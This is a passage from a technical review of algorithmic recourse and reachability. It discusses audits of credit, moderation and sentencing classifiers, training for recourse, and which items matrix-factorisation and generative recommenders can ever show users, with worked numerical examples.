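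| Mixed | 45.8% | 21.6% | 70.0% |
| Wrongly called responsive after checking training people | 37.4% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Wrongly called responsive after checking 100 random points | 12.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrongly called confined after checking training people | 0.6% | 1.1% | 20.0% |

On HELOC, an auditor who checked only the people in the training data would have declared 58 of the 155 regions responsive even though each could contain someone without recourse. On the Twitter data, the more common mistake was to call a region confined when some accounts in it could change their classification. In content moderation, that mistake could leave moderators unaware that some accounts can get past the filter.

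The 37.4% covers regions where a person without recourse could exist, however unusual their features. When Lawless and colleagues looked at the held-out half of the data, only 1.9% of all HELOC regions had passed the training check yet contained a held-out person without recourse. The figures were 3.1% for Give Me Some Credit and 15% for the Twitter data. Checking the people in the training data was therefore poor evidence that everyone who could fall in a region had recourse, but for the two loan datasets it predicted fairly well whether a sample of similar size would include someone without it. Lawless and colleagues point out that a deployed model is usually applied to far more people than a test set contains. They also repeated the experiment with training data that favoured people likely to get the desired outcome, much as a lender's records do, and the check missed more cases in all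 three datasets.

On a personal computer, ReVer took an average of 4.7 seconds per region on HELOC and less than 0.2 seconds on the other two datasets. Its speed depends on the classifier being linear. Lawless and colleagues say that the method could in principle handle any model that an integer program can represent, but that ensembles of decision trees would make the problem too large to solve without new algorithms.

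Boxes are easy to read but don't always match the shape of the group without recourse. If a lender permanently refuses people whose income and savings add up to less than some amount, those people fill a triangle, which no single box can cover without including others. ReVer can keep searching after it finds a box, adding a rule each time to exclude the boxes it already has. Lawless and colleagues ran this search over all plausible people in each dataset and found at least 100 confined boxes in every one. A developer would struggle to make sense of a list that long, but the boxes give a lower bound on how much of the region is confined, which the developer could use to compare models.

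### A sentencing score and a transplant model

ReVer needs only the model and a description of the people it covers, so outsiders can audit a published formula without personal records. Lawless and colleagues used it to audit Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, a points score that predicts whether someone convicted of a crime will reoffend. The Pennsylvania Code classifies people with fewer than 5 points as low risk (about 18% of offenders) and people with 12 or more as high risk (about 4%).

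The audit held age and gender fixed and let everything else vary, including past and current convictions, as long as the combination made sense. It tested whether age and gender alone can rule out a low-risk score, which differs from recourse in the ordinary sense because people cannot change their criminal records. ReVer found two confined regions, one of which was men aged 21 to 25. These men score at least 5 points even with the most favourable record the formula allows.

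Lawless and colleagues suggest that a finding like this might lead a developer to remove features related to age and gender. Removing gender alone would not have helped these men. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) gives men one point and women none, and it analyzes what would happen without that point. The Commission would also have lowered the low-risk cutoff from 5 points to 4. Men aged 21 to 25 get at least 4 points from other factors, so they would still not have qualified as low-risk, and neither would any women of the same age. The Commission estimated that the share of women with a low-risk score would have fallen from 30.5% to 17.3%, with no effect on men. It kept gender in the formula, largely because removing it would have made the predictions for women less accurate.

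Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation*, the sentencing form carries the same note, "Additional Information Recommended", for low-risk and high-risk offenders. The Commission had proposed leaving the risk category off the form because of concerns about labelling people as high risk. But a man aged 21 to 25 can never score as low risk, so a judge who knows the points system could work out from the note that he scored as high risk.

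Courts have had to use the instrument since July 2020, according to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *risk assessment* page listed no later version in September 2026.

Lawless and colleagues also mention a model for allocating donor livers in the United Kingdom. Citing a 2023 article in the *Financial Times*, they write that it shut out all young patients, however ill they were. They did not run ReVer on this model. Taken literally, the claim describes a confined region in which age is fixed and illness can vary. Hospital records alone could show that no young patient had received a liver through the model, but not that none ever could. An audit would also have to allow for competition between patients. Each liver can go to only a few of the people waiting, so a patient's chances depend partly on other patients'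 scores, whereas ReVer compares each score with a fixed threshold.

### Training a model to give more people recourse

Once an audit finds people whom a model shuts out, the developer can change the features or train the model differently. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, add a term for recourse to the quantity that training minimises. Let g(x) be the model's score for a person with features x, let y be 1 if the person should get the favourable outcome and 0 otherwise, and let A be the set of permitted actions. For each person in the training data, the model pays a penalty of

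loss(g(x), y) + λ · min over a in A of loss(g(x + a), 1).

The first part of the training loss penalises wrong predictions. The second is large when even the person's best permitted action leaves the score far from approval. The weight λ sets how much recourse counts relative to accuracy. Finding the best action exactly would be slow, so Ross and colleagues treat the score as linear near each person and solve a small linear program.

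This training encourages recourse, but only the choice of approval threshold guarantees it. Ross and colleagues set aside a random sample of people, called a calibration set, and use an algorithm to choose a permitted action for each person. They then calculate each person's score after their action and set the threshold low enough that nearly all of these scores pass.

A sample can support a guarantee about the population. Suppose the calibration set has 59 people, and the developer sets the threshold at their lowest score. More than 5% of the population would score below the threshold only if all 59 people came from the top 95% of scores, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A larger calibration set allows a higher threshold, because a few people in it can score below the threshold.

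Ross and colleagues call their guarantee *probably approximately has recourse*. "Approximately" means that a person drawn at random from the population has recourse with probability at least 1 − ε. "Probably" means that this holds with probability at least 1 − α over the random choice of the calibration set. Their experiments set both ε and α to 0.05, so the developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of people have recourse, provided that future applicants come from the same population as the calibration set. The guarantee is in one respect stronger than a proof that recourse exists, because it covers actions that the algorithm actually finds.

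The 95% guarantee covers all applicants, including those the model approves outright, whom Ross and colleagues count as having recourse because they need no action. A refused applicant's chance of recourse may therefore be lower than 95%. If a lender refuses 10% of applicants, half of those refused could have no recourse and the guarantee would still hold. The people without recourse could also all belong to one group, so the permitted 5% can include a whole confined region.

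Ross and colleagues tested neural networks on four datasets: census records in which the favourable outcome is an income above $50,000 (Adult), risk scores for criminal defendants (COMPAS), reoffending records from two US state courts (Bail), and the German credit data. They allowed changes to one or two features in each dataset. The table compares a standard model with one trained for recourse. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model approves most of the people it should and few of the people it should not. The last row gives the F1 of a rule that approves everybody, calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Ross and colleagues report.

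| | Adult | COMPAS | Bail | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, standard model | 83.0% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy, trained for recourse | 78.7% | 56.5% | 62.9% | 52.7% |
| Refused people with recourse, standard model | 21.0% | 57.9% | 31.7% | 80.4% |
| Refused people with recourse, trained for recourse | 49.6% | 100% | 100% | 86.4% |
| F1 with guarantee, standard model | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
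| F1 with guarantee, trained for recourse | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| F1 of approving everybody | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

Ross and colleagues conclude that their method raises recourse without noticeably reducing accuracy, but the table shows that accuracy fell by ten percentage points on COMPAS and seven on the German data. Most of the rise to 100% on COMPAS also came from refusing fewer people, since the reported rates imply that the standard model refused about 27% of people and the new one only about 2%. Adult gives the clearest evidence that the training itself works. The model still refused about 70% of people, but the share of refused people who had recourse more than doubled, while accuracy fell by four points.

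The guarantee has a similar weakness, since Ross and colleagues note that anyone can satisfy it trivially by setting the threshold to zero and approving everybody. On COMPAS, Bail and the German data, their guaranteed models had hardly better F1 scores than approving everybody. On Adult, the standard model did no better than that, but the model trained for recourse reached an F1 of 0.53 with the guarantee, compared with 0.64 when they chose its threshold without it.

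Boxer and Neill (2025), in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, argue that developers should train for more than the rate of recourse. They want advice that leads to approval when people follow it, that most refused people can get and carry out, and that treats people alike regardless of race or gender. The first two aims conflict because the constraints that make advice more reliable also leave some people with no advice, or only advice that is very hard to follow.

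They use simulated mortgage data, with gender, age, unused credit and credit score, to show how a narrow training target can go wrong. They trained a classifier to be accurate and to make the average cost of recourse equal for refused men and refused women. It wrongly refused 90% of the women who should have got a mortgage, compared with 70% of such men. Among these wrongly refused people, the rate of access to any recourse was 24% lower for women. The target did not include either gap because it compared men and women only on the average cost of recourse.

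Boxer and Neill instead train with a population-wide measure they call *burden*, which reflects whether the model approves a person, whether a refused person has any recourse, and how much that recourse costs. They report that in three data settings, models trained this way gave more people recourse, at lower cost and more fairly, than the benchmark methods did. They also think that giving advice without such training can shift responsibility onto the people a model refuses, when its designers share responsibility for whether those people can do anything useful.

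## Which items a recommender system can ever show a user

A refused loan applicant wants the lender's model to give its only other output, approval. A recommender system can have thousands of outputs, one for each item in its catalogue, and users have never heard of most of these items. If the system cannot show an item to anyone, people who rely on its recommendations will never find the item, and its maker will not reach them. Dean and colleagues work out which items a common type of recommender can never show.

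### From ratings to recommendations

A film service can store its ratings in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty, because people rate only a few of the films. Matrix factorisation predicts the missing ratings. It gives each user u a list of d numbers, called a vector and written p, and gives each film i a vector q of the same length. The predicted rating is their dot product:

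p · q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_d q_d.

The number d is the model's latent dimension. In a model with two dimensions, the first might reflect how much action a film contains and how much the user likes action, but nobody chooses these meanings. Training adjusts the vectors to bring the predictions as close as possible to the known ratings, with a penalty on long vectors to keep the model from fitting noise. Many systems also add bias terms, such as a constant for each film that is high if most people like it.

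A top-N recommender ranks the films a user has not seen by predicted rating and shows the first N. When the user adds or changes a rating, the system recalculates that user's vector and leaves the film vectors alone. In the version that Dean and colleagues analyse, the new vector is

p = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹ Qᵀr,

where Q holds the vectors of the films the user has rated, r holds the ratings, and λ is the weight of the penalty on long vectors. The user's vector is therefore a linear function of their ratings. By rating films differently, users move their vectors, and the ranking changes with them.

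A user can reach an item if some permitted change to their ratings would get it recommended. Dean and colleagues consider two action sets. With *history edits*, users can change the rating of anything they have already rated. With *reactions*, their past ratings stay fixed, but they can choose how to rate a new batch of items. The cost of an action is the size of the change from the user's existing ratings or, for new items, from the ratings the model predicts. Three measures follow:

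- The *amount of recourse* is the percentage of unseen items that a user can reach.
- The *difficulty of recourse* is the average cost of reaching those items.
- *Availability* is the percentage of all items that at least one user can reach.

The difficulty figure counts only items the user can reach, so a system could improve it by making its hardest items unreachable. It should therefore be read together with the amount of recourse. All three measures cover a single round of ratings. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) extends reachability to several rounds, in which users either revise their past ratings or choose their future ones.

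### Why some items can never come first

In a recommender that has no bias terms and shows only one item, each film can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper if d is 2. A rubber band stretched around all the points encloses their convex hull, and the points where the band turns a corner are the hull's vertices. The vector of any film that is not a vertex is a weighted average of other films' vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

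Such a film can never come first:

1. Suppose that film i is a weighted average of the others, so that qᵢ = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + ….
2. For any user vector p, the film's score is then the same weighted average of the other films' scores: p · qᵢ = w₁(p · q₁) + w₂(p · q₂) + ….
3. An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so at least one other film scores as high as film i or higher.

The argument makes no assumption about p, so it holds for every user the system could ever have. The converse is also true. If a film is a vertex, a straight line can separate it from all the others. A user whose vector points at right angles to that line, towards the film, will give it the highest score. Availability in this simple system is therefore the percentage of films that are vertices. (The main text of the paper defines the hull with weights that may add up to less than 1, which would wrongly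 exclude some films. The proof in its appendix uses weights that add up to exactly 1.)

Suppose a service has four films with vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, −1) and D = (0.2, 0.2). D lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, because 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.2C = (0.2, 0.2). The table shows the scores for four possible users.

| User's vector | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 5 | 4 | −9 | 1.8 |
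| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | −4 | 0.8 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | −5 | 1 |
| (−3, −3) | −3 | −3 | 6 | −1.2 |

The user at (2, 2) points in the same direction as D, but A and B still score higher. D can only tie for first place, and only for a user at (0, 0), for whom every film scores zero. Three of the four films can come first, so availability is 75%.

D can still be recommended in some cases. The user at (5, 0) ranks it second, so a service that showed two films would recommend it. Once that user had seen A, D would come first among the remaining films. Bias terms can also put D first. Dean and colleagues prove that a film inside the hull can come first if its bias is higher than the weighted average of the other films' biases, for every set of weights that produces its vector. If the other three films had a bias of zero, that average would be zero, so any positive bias would be enough for D. A vertex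 can come first whatever the biases are, though a film with a low bias may do so only for a user with very strong tastes.

### What one user can reach

A particular user may be unable to reach a film even if some user vector would put it first. Suppose that ratings measure how far a film is above or below average, and that somebody has rated only A. Their vector is then (r/(1 + λ), 0), where r is the rating, so changing the rating changes only the first number. If they like A, the system recommends D, and if they dislike it, the system recommends C. No rating of A will make B come first, although B is available to other users.

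If the same user also rates D, they can reach B. D's vector points in a different direction from A's, so the right pair of ratings can move the user's vector anywhere on the page. More generally, Dean and colleagues show that users can reach every available unseen item if they control the ratings of d items whose vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. The result assumes that a rating can be any number. On a one-to-five-star scale, the vector a user needs may be out of range.

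Dean and colleagues also give an upper limit on the difficulty of recourse, under some further conditions. The limit is the average distance from the user's vector to the items they can reach, multiplied by a number that grows when the films they can rate are too alike. Recourse can therefore be hard for people with unusual tastes, whose vectors are far from most items, and for people who can only rate similar films. Dean and colleagues suggest that services consider this when choosing which films to ask new users to rate. Services normally pick films that new users are likely to enjoy or that reveal most about their tastes, but they could also pick a set that helps users change their recommendations.

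### Making every item reachable without changing a recommendation

*Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) shows that a developer can make every item reachable without losing any accuracy. The method appends zero to each user's vector and √(L² − ‖q‖²) to each item's vector, where ‖q‖ is the item vector's original length and L is the original length of the longest item vector.

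In the four-film example, the longest vector is C's, with a squared length of 2.

| Film | Old vector | Squared length | Added number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| C | (−1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| D | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.08 | √1.92 ≈ 1.386 |

Every user has a zero in the third place, so the added numbers don't change any score. The user at (5, 4) becomes (5, 4, 0) and still gives A a score of 5 and D a score of 1.8. But all four films now have vectors of the same length, so they lie on a sphere. No point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it, so all four are vertices. For example, a user at (0, 0, 1) would give A and B a score of 1, C a score of 0 and D a score of 1.386, and the system would recommend D.

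Availability has risen from 75% to 100%, but nobody's recommendations have changed, so an audit that reported only availability would show a large improvement that no user had seen. D will come first only for users who move their third number away from zero, and they may have to move it a long way. A user at (5, 0, 0) would have to raise it above 10 to see D first, unless they also changed one of the other two numbers.

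For the construction to work, Curmei and colleagues also require that the user be able to rate at least d + 1 items (three here) and give each of them any number as a rating. The extended vectors of those items must be linearly independent, so that the user can move in every direction. Rated items are not candidates for recommendation, so the user would have to rate three films other than A, B, C and D. If every film the user could rate had a zero in the third place, as C does, the user's third number would stay at zero and D would remain out of reach.

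Curmei and colleagues conclude that accuracy and reachability need not conflict. Their proof supports this for the predictions a system makes before users submit new ratings. Afterward, the third number in a user's vector is usually no longer zero and affects all of that user's scores. That number comes from the lengths of the item vectors and does not represent any pattern in people's tastes, so the proof does not guarantee that the updated predictions will be as accurate as before.

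### More dimensions, more items

With one dimension, every film is a point on a line and only the two end points are vertices, so only two films in a catalogue of 10,000 could ever come first. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, point out that such a model can produce only two rankings, one by popularity and one in reverse order. They prove that for n items and d dimensions, the number of different top-K lists is at most n raised to the smaller of K and 2d. When lists are long, adding dimensions therefore raises this limit sharply.

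Coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's recommendations. In experiments on MovieLens 20M, a set of film ratings, and Epinions, a set of product ratings, models with more dimensions could cover more items. Some models had almost the same ranking accuracy but very different coverage, so a developer who compared only accuracy might choose the smaller model because it takes less storage. Coverage measures what existing users get without trying to change anything, so it can be lower than availability. Both are limited by the number of rankings a model can produce.

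In a model with more dimensions, a user also needs more ratings to be guaranteed the ability to reach every available item. With 16 dimensions, 16 suitable ratings are enough, whereas a model with 512 dimensions needs 512. A larger model can therefore have more available items and still let someone who has rated only a few items reach fewer of them.

### An audit of 10,681 films

For a system that shows one item, an auditor can check exactly whether each item is available by solving a linear program. With longer lists this soon becomes impractical, because the item can appear below many different combinations of other items. The number of inequalities grows roughly as the number of items raised to the power N. Dean and colleagues therefore propose a quicker test:

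1. Take an item and imagine a user whose vector is identical to the item's own.
2. Calculate that user's score for every item in the catalogue.
3. Pass the item if it is among the N + h highest scores, where N is the length of the list and h allows for items the user has already seen.
4. Repeat for every item and report the percentage that pass.

An item that passes is available, meaning that a user with that vector would be shown it if they had already seen enough of the items ranked above it. An item that fails may still be available, because the test tries only one user vector. For example, for a user at (0.2, 0.2), A and B both score 0.2, D scores 0.08 and C scores −0.4, so D ranks third and fails the test for a list of two. But D ranks second for a user at (5, 0), so a list of two can include it.

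Dean and colleagues ran the test on MovieLens 10M, which has about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films by 71,567 users. They trained models with 16 to 512 dimensions. With 16 dimensions, about 60% of films passed when the test allowed for histories of fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 dimensions, about 99% passed even for the shortest lists. In a second experiment, on listening records for 23,835 music artists, the smaller models did even worse.

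The 99% figure is strong evidence that nearly all films are available, because every film that passes the test is available to some possible user vector. Dean and colleagues also write that the smallest model has "only about 60% availability", but this is weaker evidence because the test gives only a lower bound. The true figure could be between 60% and 100%. An auditor could narrow the range by testing each failed film again with other vectors, such as those of real users.

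The films that failed had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than those that passed, but the two groups overlapped, so popularity did not fully determine the result. Dean and colleagues warn that the problem could reinforce itself, since people seldom rate films that the system never recommends. A simulation by Ohsaka and Togashi supports this concern. When they repeatedly retrained models on the responses to the models' own top-50 lists, the models with fewer dimensions collected data on far fewer items.

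Part of the popularity gap may come from the test itself. The MovieLens models include bias terms, and a film with low ratings tends to have a low bias. Suppose one film has the vector (0.5, 0) and a bias of −1, and another has the vector (0, 0) and a bias of 0. For a user at (0.5, 0), the first film scores 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 and ranks below the second, which scores 0. For a user at (4, 0), the first film scores 2 − 1 = 1 and ranks above the second, which still scores 0. The test checks only the first user, so an unpopular film can fail it even if someone with stronger tastes could reach that film.

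Dean and colleagues also estimated how much recourse 100 randomly chosen users had among the 1,000 most-rated films. They note that considering only popular films and allowing ratings on a continuous scale both make recourse look more common than it is. When users could edit their histories, the share of films they could reach rose quickly with the number of films they had rated, then levelled off. It levelled off early in small models, while large models gave more recourse to users with long histories.

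The pattern reversed when users could only react to five new films: smaller models offered more recourse, since five ratings can affect a larger share of 16 dimensions than of 512. Five random films gave users slightly more recourse than the five the model expected them to like best. In a separate test with 20 new films, random films also reduced the effort needed to reach a chosen film. A service that always shows people what they are predicted to like may therefore make it harder for them to change what they see next.

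Availability is also defined for each item separately. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) shows that a system able to recommend every item may still be unable to recommend certain items together. Suppose four films have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). All four are vertices, so each can come first. But the first and third always have opposite scores, as do the second and fourth, so a top-two list can never contain both films of an opposite pair, except through a tie. A user who enjoys two dissimilar genres may therefore be shown only one of them at a time.

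### When the maker of an item acts

No user can make D come first in the original two-dimensional model, but moving its vector to (0.6, 0.6) would be enough to make it a vertex. A user at (1, 1) would then give D a score of 1.2, compared with 1 each for A and B. In matrix factorisation, film-makers cannot make this change directly, because the system learns the vectors from ratings. Other recommenders describe items by features that the items' makers can edit, such as a summary or a price.

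Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023) propose *RecRec*, a method for finding recourse for these content providers. They cite interviews with Airbnb hosts, freelancers and online sellers who could not work out what determined their rankings and had resorted to trial and error. In the recommenders they study, an item scores highly for a user if it resembles items that the user rated highly. RecRec adjusts the item's features in small steps to raise its total score across a target group of users, with a penalty on the size of the changes. Once the item enters a user's top ten, RecRec drops that user from the total so that further changes are aimed at the others. At the end, it undoes the smallest changes as long as this does not lower the success rate too much.

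Verma and colleagues tested RecRec on films, advertisements and books, starting with items whose average rank was between 11 and 101. To save time, they optimised for a small sample of the target group and measured success across the whole group. On the film dataset, the recommended changes put the item into the top ten for everyone in the target group, even when the sample contained only 1% of its members. On the other two datasets, the success rate was usually above 80% with small samples and reached 100% with larger ones. The changes hardly affected other recommendations.

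These figures overstate what providers can do. Verma and colleagues treat every feature of a book as changeable, including its genre and number of reviews, and they also allow changes to an advertisement's brand. For films they allow changes only to the summary, which is more realistic. But their chart indicates that RecRec changed roughly 15% or more of about 9,500 text features, and no film-maker could make over 1,400 changes to a short summary and still describe the same film. Because RecRec relies on gradient descent, it can also recommend impossible changes, such as giving an advertisement two brands.

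Providers also compete for the ten places in a top-ten list, but RecRec holds all other items fixed. If many providers followed its advice at once, most of them could not get the promised result.

### Neural networks and language models

The geometry still applies to neural networks that end in a dot product. However the network calculates the user's vector, it scores each item by taking the dot product of that vector and the item's vector, so an item inside the hull cannot come first. Ohsaka and Togashi apply their limit on the number of rankings to these networks too.

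Language models choose their next word in a similar way, so some words may be impossible for them to rank first. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 language and translation models for such words. They found some in 13, but the words were very rare and unlikely to affect quality. This fits the MovieLens result that almost every film passes when a model has enough dimensions.

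Returning every possible set of items is harder than returning every individual item. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko et al., 2025) studies search systems that represent each query and document as a vector of length 1. It gives a lower bound on the number of dimensions a system needs if, for every set of k documents out of n, some query must score those k above all the others by at least a fixed margin. Each set needs its own query vector, and the margin forces these vectors apart, so only a limited number fit into a given number of dimensions. With a margin of 0.2 and a million documents, the system needs at least 52 dimensions to return every set of 10 and at least 3,296 to return every set of 1,000. The true requirement can be much higher. For sets of two out of 100 documents, the bound is 4, but Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 dimensions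 when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the task.

Many recent recommenders generate recommendations instead of scoring the whole catalogue. These *generative* recommenders give each item a short code, called a semantic ID, and use a neural network to generate codes one symbol at a time from the user's history. To save computation, beam search keeps only the most promising partial codes at each step. If it drops the beginning of an item's code, the system cannot recommend that item in that round, even if the remaining symbols would have scored highly.

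Zou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ReSID*, measured how often the search loses items that users went on to choose. With 20 partial codes kept at each step, it lost 90.2% of the less popular items and 58.7% of the popular ones. It had already dropped 62.5% of the less popular items after two of a code's six symbols. Zou and colleagues changed the search to favour less common codes that fit the user's interests, and to accept codes that nearly match an item. When they deployed the new system on a shopping platform, the less popular items' share of exposure rose by 4%.

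Generative recommenders can also lose items through the codes they use to represent them. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026) reports that TIGER, an influential generative recommender, kept only 29.9% of the plausible recommendations that users later chose once the codes had narrowed the options. In *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?*, Peng, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that such systems perform poorly on new items whose codes contain symbols or combinations that were missing or rare in training. *Expressiveness Limits of Autoregressive Semantic ID Generation in Generative Recommendation* (2026) shows that models tend to give similar probabilities to items whose codes start the same way, which restricts the preferences they can express.

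These papers often use the word "reachability", but they measure which items the system misses given each user's actual history. Dean and colleagues instead ask whether any change in behaviour could get an item recommended. The search may drop an item for one history but return it for another, so a loss rate of 90% does not mean that 90% of the less popular items are unavailable.

In *Beyond Semantic IDs* (Sun, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), making every item eligible for recommendation did little to help unpopular ones. The paper replaces the codes and beam search with a network that produces a single vector and scores every item against it. All the item vectors have length 1, so every item with its own distinct vector is a vertex of their convex hull and would come first for some vector the network might produce. Yet on MovieLens 1M, when a user's next film was in the least popular quarter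 of the catalogue, it appeared in the top 100 only 26.4% of the time, averaged over films. For the most popular quarter, the figure was 70.0%. The paper's version of TIGER, which uses beam search, had almost the same gap, at 25.8% and 68.6%.

Language models can also search a recommender for the user. *AgentRecommender* (2026) describes an agent that explores a provider's recommender to find items that meet the user's requirements, and reports that it succeeded for films, music and shopping where the providers' own systems did not. Such an agent could do much of the work of finding the right ratings or clicks. But if it relies entirely on the provider's recommendations, it can find only the items that some sequence of actions would make the recommender show.

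## From possible outcomes to probable ones

Most of the audits described so far establish whether an outcome is possible, but Dean and colleagues point out that such audits do not show whether it is probable. A service can give its users recourse that hardly anyone will use. Dean and colleagues warn of "an appearance of fairness without substance" if an audit's cost function doesn't match how people behave.

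Suppose a film service wants to know whether a user will ever see a documentary that it ranks far down their list. Four quantities are relevant to this question, and each requires different assumptions.

| Quantity | What it measures | What the auditor has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Whether any permitted action gets the film recommended | The action set |
| Cost | How hard the easiest such action is | The action set and a cost function |
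| Maximum reachability | The highest probability of a recommendation that the user could bring about | The action set and any randomness in how the system picks films |
| Expected probability | How often the system will actually recommend the film | All of the above except cost, plus how likely the user is to take each action |

Only the expected probability is a forecast. The auditor calculates it by multiplying the probability of each action by the probability that the system recommends the film after that action, then adding the results. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for generative models, between what a model can produce and what users manage to get from it.

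An action's cost has no fixed relation to the probability that someone will take it, though cost can look like a forecast because it may stand for how unlikely the action is. For example, an auditor who knows that applicants must move some feature by 39 percentiles still doesn't know how many of them would make that change.

For new ratings, Dean and colleagues measure cost as the distance from the model's own predictions. If the model predicts five stars for a film and the user honestly gives it two, that rating has a cost of three, even though it is the one this user is most likely to give. They acknowledge that their choice may give the model too large a role.

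### The best case over all actions

Many recommenders choose partly at random, to add variety or to learn more about people's tastes. If every film has some small chance of appearing, then every film is possible and feasibility tells an auditor very little. Curmei and colleagues therefore define the maximum reachability of item i for user u as

ρ*(u, i) = max over a in A(u) of P(the system recommends i to u after action a).

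The simplest case is an *epsilon-greedy* system, which shows the film with the highest score with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random from the rest. With ε = 0.1 and 101 candidate films, the documentary's maximum reachability is 0.9 if some action would put it first, and 0.1/100, or 0.001, if no action would.

Now suppose that one user in a thousand takes the action that puts the documentary first, and that everyone else has some other film at the top. The average probability of seeing the documentary is

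0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0019.

In 10,000 recommendations, the documentary would appear about 19 times, compared with 10 times for a film that nobody can bring to the top. Its maximum reachability is 900 times higher, but it would appear less than twice as often. If one user in ten took the action, the documentary would appear about 909 times, with no change to the system or its audit.

The expected probability cannot exceed maximum reachability, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. A low maximum therefore means that users will rarely see the film, however they behave within the action set, but a high maximum is compatible with almost any level of exposure. Curmei and colleagues accept this limit so that they don't have to model behaviour. They need to know only what the interface lets people do, so any barrier they find comes from the system's design. They note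 that reaching the maximum could require users to know the model's internal structure and act on it perfectly, and they call reachability a necessary but not sufficient condition.

A user also cannot reach the maxima for different films at the same time. All 101 films could have a maximum of 0.9 for the same user, but the ratings that bring one film to the top push another down.

Curmei and colleagues concentrate on a selection rule called *softmax*, which gives every film a chance that grows with its score s:

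P(i) = exp(βsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ).

When β is 0, the system picks evenly among all the films. As β grows, it picks the top film more and more reliably. To find a user's best action, the auditor minimises the negative logarithm of this probability,

log Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ(a)) − βsᵢ(a),

where sⱼ(a) is film j's score after action a. If the smallest value is γ, maximum reachability is e^(−γ).

This problem is convex if the scores are linear in the ratings that the user controls and those ratings can take any value in a range. Convexity means that any locally best solution is also the best overall. Matrix factorisation meets the first condition if the film vectors stay fixed. On a service that accepts only whole stars, the calculated best action may be a rating of 3.7, so the result is still an upper bound, but users may be unable to reach it.

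A small example shows how randomness affects the best case. Suppose the system has two films left to show, a documentary and a rival film. The documentary's score equals the user's rating of a similar film, from 1 to 5. That rating is now 3, and the user's best action is to raise it to 5. The rival film's score is fixed. The last column gives the *lift*, the best-case probability divided by the present one.

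| Rival's score | β | Present probability | Best case | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.993 | 148 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.269 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.0067 | about 21,900 |

Making the system less random raises the best case towards 1 when the rival scores 4, because the documentary can overtake it, and lowers the best case towards 0 when the rival scores 6, because the documentary can't. Curmei and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, although their proof doesn't handle ties for first place properly. Lift rises with β against both rivals. In the last row it is very large, yet the user still has less than a 1% chance of seeing the documentary.

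### An audit of films, music and news

Curmei and colleagues ran their main audit on MovieLens 1M, which has about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. They compared matrix factorisation with a *neighbourhood model*, which predicts a user's rating of a film from their ratings of similar films. The simulated users could change their ratings of randomly chosen films they had already seen, rate randomly chosen new films, or rate the films the system ranked highest for them.

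More random selection raised films' best-case probability on average, but less random selection produced more films with a best case above 5%, mostly ones that a user could bring to first place or close to it. Giving users control over more ratings always helped, most of all when the system was less random.

Which films users could rate had little effect on the average lift for matrix factorisation but a large effect in the neighbourhood model. In the neighbourhood model, changing past ratings worked best. Rating the films at the top of the list achieved little, because those films resemble one another and a rating affects only similar films.

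The audit also tested whether users could counteract popularity bias. For each film, Curmei and colleagues averaged the probability of a recommendation across users, first without any action and then in the best case. They compared both averages with the film's average rating. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Without action | Best case |
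|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Neighbourhood model | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Curmei and colleagues conclude that the neighbourhood model will favour popular films regardless of what users do, whereas any such bias in a deployed matrix factorisation system is partly due to users' behaviour. They found a similarly weak best-case link with popularity when they applied matrix factorisation to music and news.

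The conclusion about the neighbourhood model is too strong. The figures in the table come from simulated users who could rate only the next ten films on their list, the least effective kind of action in that model. Users who could edit their histories might be able to weaken the bias. For matrix factorisation, a correlation of 0.57 means that well-rated films keep some advantage even in the best case. The result also depends on how popularity is defined, since Curmei and colleagues saw no clear bias when they used a film's number of ratings instead of its average rating.

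Finally, they counted how many films each user could see with a better-than-random chance. Users could raise this number well above its starting level by acting. It was somewhat higher for people who had rated more films, with a correlation of 0.48 before acting and 0.53 in the best case. For news, the correlation before acting was only 0.05.

### Randomness and other users

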